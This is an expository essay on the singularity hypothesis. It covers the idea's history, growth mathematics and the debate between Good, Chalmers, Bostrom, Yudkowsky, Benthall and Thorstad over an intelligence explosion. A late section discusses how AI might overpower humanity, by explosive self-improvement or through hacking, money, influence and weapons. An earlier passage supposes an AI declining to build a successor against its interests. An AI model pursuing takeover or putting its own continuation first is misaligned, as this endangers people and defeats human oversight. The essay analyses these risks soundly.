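# The singularity hypothesis: whether technological and organisational growth converge on one runaway endpoint

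## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that growth in technology or intelligence feeds on itself, so it will run away within a short time and transform the world in ways that ordinary forecasting can't predict. The best-known version concerns machine intelligence. People build AI systems that help to build better ones, which then do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Other versions concern technology as a whole, or the world economy. Supporters often add that the process leads to the same outcome no matter who starts it or where.

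Writers in a rival tradition reply that corporations and states are artificial systems that pursue goals and build up their own powers, so humanity has already lived through one singularity. Both positions combine claims that can be true or false independently, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating those claims as one.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute to him. Ulam sent the typescript to Robert Oppenheimer that December, and the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed the tribute in May 1958. After recalling von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, Ulam (1957) describes in one sentence a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading up to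 "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not give von Neumann's exact words or make clear which of the two men put it that way, and his account of the conversation does not mention machines or intelligence.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by shooting up to infinity. Von Neumann's own published writing on the subject was more practical. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he described an accelerating industrial revolution that was running out of geographical and political room. He saw this as a limit on safety and said explicitly that it was not a limit on progress.

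The word "singularity" took on its modern sense in a talk at a NASA symposium by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence but said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence might come from computers, from networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Vinge argued that once such minds drove progress, "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the idea in print.

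The inventor Ray Kurzweil then moved the word back towards technology in general. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He too cites the von Neumann line, and takes from it the idea that human progress is exponential, which goes beyond what Ulam wrote. He adds that growth rates "will still be finite" and will look vertical only to biologically unenhanced people.

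### Three meanings in use

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and sorted them into three main groups, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the field in the same way and distinguished a modest and a strong version of each.

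On the accelerating-change view, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, technological change leads to faster change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress also follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. In the modest version of Vinge's prediction-horizon view, minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than new gadgets would. In the strong version, they will make it absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict a chess program's moves would have to play as well as the program does.

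The intelligence-explosion view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence climbs far past human level before it meets physical limits.

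Yudkowsky argues that the strong versions of the singularity hypothesis contradict one another, although the modest versions support one another. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 rejects the claim that the future becomes unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist. They also assume that researchers running at machine speed would not change the trend.

The strong prediction horizon seems the weakest of these claims. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor replies that lesser minds can still draw some simple conclusions about greater ones. The chess case supports this, because a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win. And if nothing past the singularity were predictable, there would be no basis for saying that it leads to a single endpoint.

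Academic definitions have since become narrower. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. *The technological singularity definition* (2016), from the people behind the 2013 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, similarly lists superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Neither definition requires a single endpoint.

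The term "intelligence explosion" has no fixed meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses it for any rapid escalation of capabilities, including growth that doesn't approach infinity at a particular date. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because they define the term differently.

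### Growth in small numbers

A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Toolmakers, for example, use good tools to make better ones. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably have such loops, so finding one is very weak evidence of runaway growth.

The loop's strength matters because diminishing returns usually counteract it. The easy improvements are made first, so each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. If a team needs 100 days of work for one 10 per cent improvement and 150 days for the next, its better tools must make it one and a half times as fast just to keep improving at the same rate.

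Economists measure this strength with an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which new progress per year changes when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent. For example, a technology of size 1 might start out growing at 10 per cent a year and then double three times.

| Elasticity of yearly progress to the level reached | Growth rate at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Years for each doubling |
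|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 7.1%, 5%, 3.5% | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| 1 | 10% throughout | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 2 | 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the feedback loop still operates and the technology keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, so the doubling time stays constant.

If the elasticity stays constant above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The doubling times in the bottom row halve at each step, so their total approaches ten years but never exceeds it. The formula therefore gives infinity at year ten, which modellers call a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. As Ord explains, the claim is only that a hyperbola might fit some stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives, and that stretch could be brief yet cover an enormous range of capability.

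Growth can also keep speeding up without a singularity, a date at which it becomes infinite. Ord's example of this kind of super-exponential growth is a capability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern holds for a year, the capability ends up about 300 times larger, but it never becomes infinite.

Growth that approaches a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic. If the ceiling is 100 and the 10 per cent growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room left, the rate is 9.9 per cent at size 1, 5 per cent at size 50 and 1 per cent at size 90. The yearly gain is largest at the halfway point, and some writers have used "singularity" for that moment, when progress is fastest and about to slow.

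The early part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential, because growth rates of 9.9 and 10 per cent look alike in any real data. Kurzweil tells a parable about a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of his lake. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The parable illustrates well how exponential growth catches people out, as Kurzweil intends, but the pads cannot double an eighth time because they have already filled the lake.

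### Acceleration, runaway and convergence

The hypothesis contains three separate claims. The first is that growth accelerates, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. Exponential growth does not qualify, even though the absolute increase gets larger every year, and this distinction often causes misunderstanding between opposing sides of the debate. The second claim is that growth runs away, meaning that acceleration causes further acceleration until, within a short time, ordinary forecasting no longer works. A finite-time singularity is the most extreme model of a runaway, but growth can run away without one. The third claim is that growth converges, so that many different starting points lead to the same end state.

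Progress can accelerate without becoming runaway growth. Suppose an AI company needs ten months to produce each new system, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI tools repeatedly halve the coding time, the cycle drops to 7.5 months, then to 6.25, and gradually approaches five. Progress may end up nearly twice as fast, but it can't go beyond that until something speeds up the experiments as well. The experiments are a bottleneck, an input that the company cannot easily replace. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely be better at some parts of the work than at others, which would produce this kind of spurt.

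A runaway can happen without convergence. In his 1873 essay *Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular" points, including a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and the little spark that sets a great forest alight. Once the rock starts to fall, nothing stops it. In a passage that appears in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Maxwell imagines standing on a watershed where "an imperceptible deviation" decides which of two valleys we descend into, so we are certain to descend but could end up in either valley.

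Vinge held much the same view about his own Singularity. He thought it would come if it was possible, because each advance in automation would give such a competitive advantage that any ban would fail. But he also compared it to an avalanche triggered by small things, and thought people were free to set the initial conditions. Kurzweil comes much closer to claiming convergence. In the last of his six epochs, intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the matter and energy of the universe.

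Ord gives a further reason to distinguish runaway growth from convergence. An intelligence explosion might stall long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, contrary to a tacit assumption in many discussions. It might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Two explosions that stop at different limits could produce quite different worlds.

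### Why organisations belong in the question

An attractor is a state towards which a system moves from many different starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom. A system can therefore converge without much acceleration or any runaway growth. The claim that growth converges on one endpoint means that history has an attractor and would move towards it whatever people decide to do now.

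An optimising system is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes over others, whether it is an organism, an organisation or a program. A chess program steers towards won positions from almost any opening, and a company steers towards profit through changes of staff, product and law. The essay *Defining optimization* concedes that most definitions would include any system with an attractor, even the marble, though few people would find the marble interesting. A corporation therefore qualifies easily, but it is harder to establish whether it can use what it gains to get better at steering.

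Many organisations can use what they gain to grow further, up to a point. A company that earns 10 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests all the earnings doubles its capital in about seven years. A state can tax its land, use the revenue to pay an army and take more land. Size may also improve how an organisation works. Sandberg quotes the economist Alfred Marshall's law of increasing return, under which more labour and capital generally lead to better organisation, which makes the labour and capital more productive.

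AI companies run both kinds of loop at once. Better systems bring in revenue, which pays for the computing power used to make still better systems. A model of machines improving machines is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the company's finances. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this feedback is already under way inside individual firms, and they think it could speed up AI even without much effect on the wider economy.

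Organisations also have a track record, which self-improving AI mostly lacks. If reinvestment alone were enough for runaway growth, some empire or trading company should have achieved it by now. Either none has, because something reliably stops them, or the rival tradition is right that the modern world is itself the result of runaway growth.

### What could count as evidence

Very little evidence bears on acceleration, runaway and convergence all at once. Philosophical arguments can identify the premises an intelligence explosion needs, and mathematical models can show which assumptions make a feedback loop run away, but neither can establish that those premises or assumptions are true. Long-run records of population and economic output can help show whether growth has accelerated in the past. Data on cities, companies and states can show whether things that reinvest keep growing, level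 off or die, but judging how much of this applies to AI requires comparing it closely with corporations.

Studies of the returns to AI research estimate the elasticities, while tests of AI systems as researchers and AI companies' own records indicate how much of the work of improving AI is already automated. Surveys show what specialists expect, and the accuracy of earlier predictions that gave dates provides some idea of how far to trust those expectations. The evidence on convergence is mostly argument about whether competition or shared goals would lead every path to the same state, and whether one developer could get far ahead of the others.

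Ord identifies a weakness in all the measurements. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen yet. An elasticity above 1 over some stretch is evidence for a singularity and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive without a strong assumption about the shape of the rest of the curve.

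## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The case for an intelligence explosion began as a few sentences by I. J. Good. Later writers turned them into numbered premises and then into an equation. Supporters and sceptics disagree mostly about how much harder a machine becomes to improve as it gets better.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with a short deduction. In steps, it runs like this:

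1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow almost entirely from the definition. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at engineering. Step 4 needs more support than Good gives it, since the better machines might be only slightly better, or each might take longer to design than the last. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later literature is an attempt to justify that certainty.

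He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes that condition, while Chalmers and Yudkowsky end their quotations just before it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his deduction doesn't depend on it.

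### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's leap into smaller steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse. The argument is then:

1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
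2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales are far longer than those of most advocates, so his conclusion could come true through steady growth over a few decades, without any acceleration.

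For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second premise relies on what he calls extendible methods, which can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Programmers usually improve a program soon after it first works, and the same is true of learning algorithms. Some methods are not extendible. People usually create human-level intelligence by having children, but improving the process of conception does not make the children more intelligent. Similarly, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy think better than the original.

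Good's argument depends mainly on its third premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. That takes about 25 years if each generation takes six months, and less than one year if each takes a week. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations follow.

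Chalmers suggests that denying proportionality may be the best way to oppose the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he responded to 26 commentaries and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on this objection.

Some critics doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and some correlation between that ability and the abilities people care about. This seems right, but the correlation then has to be proved too, since a machine that became superb at programming might stay mediocre at diplomacy.

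His list of what could go wrong has three parts:

- **Structural obstacles** stop the loop itself. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles** leave the loop running but confine it to abilities that matter little to anyone.
- **Defeaters** prevent people or machines from using an ability they have. Some are situational, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might refuse to build AI+, or an AI+ might decide that a successor was not in its interests.

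Chalmers thought the motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent a singularity, but he was less sure that governments would act to stop one. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power would then succeed first.

He separates all this from an argument about speed that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the processors, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. No machine needs to become more intelligent for this to happen. But the work behind each doubling has to consist entirely of thinking, and faster thinking does not make chip factories quicker to build.

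### Returns on reinvested thinking

Chalmers asks whether gains in intelligence keep pace from one generation of machines to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about investment, asking how much more intelligent a machine becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Engineers describe a reactor by k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k and no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a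 second. So the time one cycle of a feedback loop takes, called the generation time, can matter as much as the return on each cycle. The reactor is best read as an explanation of terms, since Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy.

He then describes three positions. If the return is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most hard problems have enormous numbers of possible solutions, so on this view useful results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.9, and investing those as well raises the next return by less than 0.01. If the return is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as machines do more of its cognitive work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted an economic doubling time of between a month and a year. Yudkowsky himself thinks the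 return is well above 1 and comes with little delay, because an AI can rewrite its software or buy more computers without waiting for new factories.

His main evidence is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. And all the growth since then, from farming to computers, happened even though no one could enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent of both.

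The second point is better than the first. Human history leaves out the most direct kind of reinvestment, so it is a poor guide to what happens when that becomes possible. The fossil record shows only that natural selection met no barrier along one lineage, the one that produced the people asking the question. It reveals little about how hard it would be for an engineer to make the next improvement to a very different kind of mind. Also, a constant k above 1 produces only exponential growth, so what Yudkowsky calls an explosion could be very quick without its growth rate increasing.

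### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom put the same question as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, whether from the system itself, the project that owns it or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gives no units for any of these and calls the expression qualitative.

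Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise for two reasons. A machine that reaches human level will attract money and researchers. Later it may pass a point he calls the crossover, after which most of its improvement comes from its own efforts. From then on, each gain in ability also increases the effort going into the next one.

He also thinks recalcitrance could be low around the human level. A single missing insight might be all that holds an AI back, and finding it would then take the system from below human level to far above it. A machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but vastly faster, might master the Library of Congress in weeks. Spending about a million dollars on more computers could also give a program that starts on one PC thousands of times the computing power. By contrast, he considers organisations highly recalcitrant. People put vast effort into improving them,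 which he guesses raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

Bostrom concludes that the passage from human level to strong superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades. His case for low recalcitrance has held up less well than the rest of his argument. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* called it weak, because unread text and unused hardware offer one-off gains that developers have probably already used. The objection now looks right about the text, since large language models are trained on much of the internet, whereas Bostrom's gain goes to a machine that reaches human level without having read it. The hardware gain is also smaller for a system that already fills a data centre, a possibility Bostrom raised himself. His argument therefore rests mainly on his claim about optimisation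 power.

### One equation, three futures

Whether growing optimisation power is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as that power grows. Suppose a machine does all its own improving, so that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Its intelligence starts at 1, and the numbers are chosen so that, however recalcitrance changes, it initially grows at half a unit per unit of time.

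| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Equation | Time 1 | Time 10 | Time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (2/I) | dI/dt = I²/2 | 2 | infinite since time 2 | infinite since time 2 |
| Stays at 2 | dI/dt = I/2 | 1.65 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| Rises (1 + I) | dI/dt = I/(1 + I) | 1.56 | 8.8 | about 18 |

In the bottom row, the machine also puts everything it has into self-improvement and never stops improving. But each unit of ability makes the next harder to gain, so its ability eventually grows by about one unit per unit of time. At time 1, the two lower rows still differ by only 6 per cent.

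Arguments about recalcitrance settle whether growth speeds up, but not whether it is fast. That also depends on how long a unit of time is, which the table does not specify. If a unit is a day, the machine in the bottom row becomes 18 times as intelligent in under three weeks, which most people would call an explosion whatever the shape of the curve. If it is a decade, the growth in the middle row takes two centuries.

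In his best-known illustration, which belongs in the top row, Bostrom supposes that people apply constant effort to a system that doubles in ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as ability rises. Once the system supplies as much effort as everyone else combined, its ability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite ability. He adds that physical limits would break the pattern before then, if nothing else did.

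### Benthall on the limits of prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015, released as a preprint in 2017), Sebastian Benthall argues that recalcitrance must eventually rise. In his equation, optimisation power and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence. The bottom row of the table shows the simplest case. Growth is then linear in the long run, so he concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion.

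To show that rising recalcitrance is realistic, he examines prediction, which nearly every intelligent activity requires. He models a predictor that starts with a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It can improve in only four ways:

- **Accuracy:** it can carry out the update more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
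- **Speed:** it can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** it cannot intelligently choose a better one, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data.
- **Data:** it can collect more or better data, but only by dealing with the outside world.

This rules out endless self-improvement by an isolated program, but not an intelligence explosion. Benthall accepts that a system could acquire faster hardware and better data, and that how hard this is depends on its surroundings. He lists the recalcitrance of data as "unknown". Hardware and content are two of the three things that Bostrom expects a machine to improve. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of proof in 2013, when he discussed a definition of self-improvement that applies only to isolated systems. He says that one can prove such systems improve very slowly, but that this proves nothing about an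 AI that earns money and buys more server time.

Even for a machine confined to a box, a limit matters only when the machine is near it. Perfect updating over a rich set of hypotheses takes far more computation than any real system can perform, so there may be a great deal of room for better approximations. Benthall shows that this room is finite but does not estimate how much is left.

Benthall is also wrong to say that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing in intelligence". When Bostrom introduces the term, he says that designers often make the easiest improvements first, and he describes the resulting diminishing returns as increasing recalcitrance. He expects recalcitrance to rise again in brain emulations once programmers have removed the obvious inefficiencies. He also argues that a fast transition could happen while recalcitrance was rising moderately,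 as long as optimisation power grew quickly enough. His worked equations, however, cover only constant and falling recalcitrance.

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* claims in its title to be a refutation, but a commenter in the paper's online discussion pointed out that it describes its own case as "not a decisive argument". The commenter also noted that the paper suggests regulating computing hardware and data storage, which would be odd if there were no danger.

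### Thorstad's five objections

David Thorstad criticises the hypothesis more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is coherent as an idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that growth would accelerate and continue until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that growth that fast, for that long, is so unusual that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it likely. Bostrom partly agrees, admitting that a transformation of the world within hours, or even years, has no precedent outside myth and religion. The objection seems right against predictions of an explosion within minutes or days. It has less force against Chalmers, who allows decades and whose argument does not need growth to accelerate. It also supports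 only a low starting probability, so he needs the other four objections to show that the probability should stay low.

The next argument against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that intelligent machines will face the same problem, because the remaining ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking.

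That is true, but in an intelligence explosion the research effort grows as the research succeeds. In the middle row of the table, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before, but growth stays exponential because the machine also supplies twice the effort. For transistors, the effort required rose much more slowly, increasing eighteenfold over some 21 doublings, or about 14 per cent per doubling. Thorstad accepts in a footnote that his claim concerns the output from a fixed amount of research, not how much research machines would supply. The objection succeeds only if difficulty grows faster than the supply of effort, and he does not compare the two. Later work on the returns to AI research tries to make that comparison.

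The third objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium in a chain reaction, looks for ways round obstacles. Neither shows how many of the bottlenecks can be avoided. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck "is enough to slow growth", but overstates the point in his summary by saying that one would halt an intelligence explosion. AI research at ten times today's speed would still be extraordinary, though slower than a runaway.

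Thorstad's fourth objection is that physical limits will constrain growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. Chalmers concedes that the laws of physics rule out literal infinity, but replies that human brains are very unlikely to be close to the limit, because evolution would have had to stop there by coincidence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit lies just above human intelligence, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point that growth can slow long before it reaches a limit, while engineers search for a method to replace an exhausted one.

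Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each field computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

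Growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had already warned that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly ask supporters for a measure on which growth is explosive and also matters. Without one, though, the claim that intelligence grows slowly is as poorly defined as the claim that it grows explosively. It would be more useful to measure how much AI research a system gets done, because that research feeds back into building better systems.

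### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns hold up over many generations. Thorstad also objects that it treats design ability as intelligence, although many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both objections are fair. Chalmers needs proportionality for only a limited number of generations, but if that number is 49, one case from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't establish it.

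Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance into three groups. He finds the gains from better emulations, bigger libraries and faster hardware plausible but modest. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it "has only taken us so far", though the comparison is weakened by the fact that no single person has read it. He thinks the idea that one software insight might produce superintelligence, or that general reasoning might suddenly overtake specialised skills, restates the original hope without evidence. He is right that Bostrom describes how these things could happen but gives little reason to expect them.

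Thorstad calls the third group, the illustration with the 18-month doublings, a misreading of history. Transistor counts do not measure intelligence, and the effort needed to keep doubling them rose. Bostrom acknowledges the rising effort in an endnote and says that advances in software might make up the difference. Thorstad wrongly concludes that hardware became more recalcitrant over the period. He defines recalcitrance, as Bostrom does, by the effort needed for one more unit. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but by 2014 a doubling added about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, so effort per additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. This dispute also depends on the choice of measure, because Thorstad's conclusion can still hold for intelligence, but only if intelligence lags very far behind hardware.

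Together, Thorstad's objections show that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom have not established the intelligence explosion hypothesis. But the objections don't establish his stronger claim that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", because the most important ones depend on comparisons he doesn't make.

### Danger without an explosion

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the intelligence explosion as a premise in an argument that AI could destroy humanity. A machine that improved fast enough could overpower everyone before they could react, and it might well have goals that conflict with human survival. If the explosion is improbable, this argument is much weaker.

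Other arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe do not assume an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites work by Ajeya Cotra (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Carlsmith's argument relies on fairly ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad commends this work but thinks it faces three difficulties that the intelligence explosion argument avoided. First, slower progress gives rivals and governments time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system would end up in control. Second, less powerful machines may be unable to cause a large enough catastrophe, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. Third, if the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless, and later generations will be better placed to do it.

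The second difficulty is serious, and anyone who predicts extinction from ordinary abilities needs to explain in detail how it would happen. The first assumes that the threat comes from a single system, although many systems run by different groups could also take control away from people. The third does not distinguish how fast AI improves from how far it still has to go. Slow growth puts the danger far off only if AI starts from a low level, because machines that were already close to dangerous could soon become so even if they improved slowly.

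## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing growth

Most models of runaway growth start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is whatever is growing, such as a country's technology or the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the time scale. The growth exponent, p, is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which means that when A rises by 1%, its speed of growth rises by about p%.

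### What the exponent does

Suppose k is 1 and A starts at 1, so that growth begins at the same speed whatever the exponent p. By time 0.9, A reaches about 2.1 if p is 1/2, about 2.5 if p is 1, and 10 if p is 2. As time approaches 1, A approaches 2.25 in the first case and about 2.7 in the second, but grows without limit in the third.

With p = 2, a system that has just doubled grows four times as fast and must grow twice as much to double again, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1/2 a unit of time, the next ones take 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many fit into one unit. With exponents of 1 or less, the doubling times never get shorter.

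Any constant exponent above 1 eventually leads to infinity, but this may take a long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that, with these starting values, A becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1), which is time 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of 1.01, A is about 38,000 at time 10, compared with 22,000 for an exponential, and the two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. By time 90, A would be a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, so growth would have reached some physical limit long before the singularity. With an exponent of 2, a developer that started 10 per cent ahead of its rival would reach 110 at time 0.9, when the rival would be at 10. The exponent therefore also affects whether one developer can leave the others behind.

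### Jones's model of research

The equation doesn't explain where the exponent comes from. Economists derive it from a model of research, which they build up in steps.

Ideas differ from machines in that any number of people can use one at the same time. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, A, and new ideas come from researchers, L. The simplest assumption is that each researcher raises technology by a fixed percentage a year:

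dA/dt = δLA

Here δ stands for the productivity of a single researcher. This equation implies that twice as many researchers will make technology grow twice as fast. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that industrialised economies had not behaved this way, and he proposed a modified model that fits their record. In the notation he has used since, it is:

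dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The first change is the exponent λ, which accounts for duplicated research. Researchers working at the same time sometimes pursue the same discovery, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the yearly output of ideas takes four times as many researchers.

The second change is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology quadruples, the same team achieves half the percentage growth it did before. If β is 1, the team adds a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

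This model does not produce runaway growth if all the researchers are human. If their number is constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Growth can stay exponential only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which eventually requires a growing population. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) adds that if population shrinks, technology levels off.

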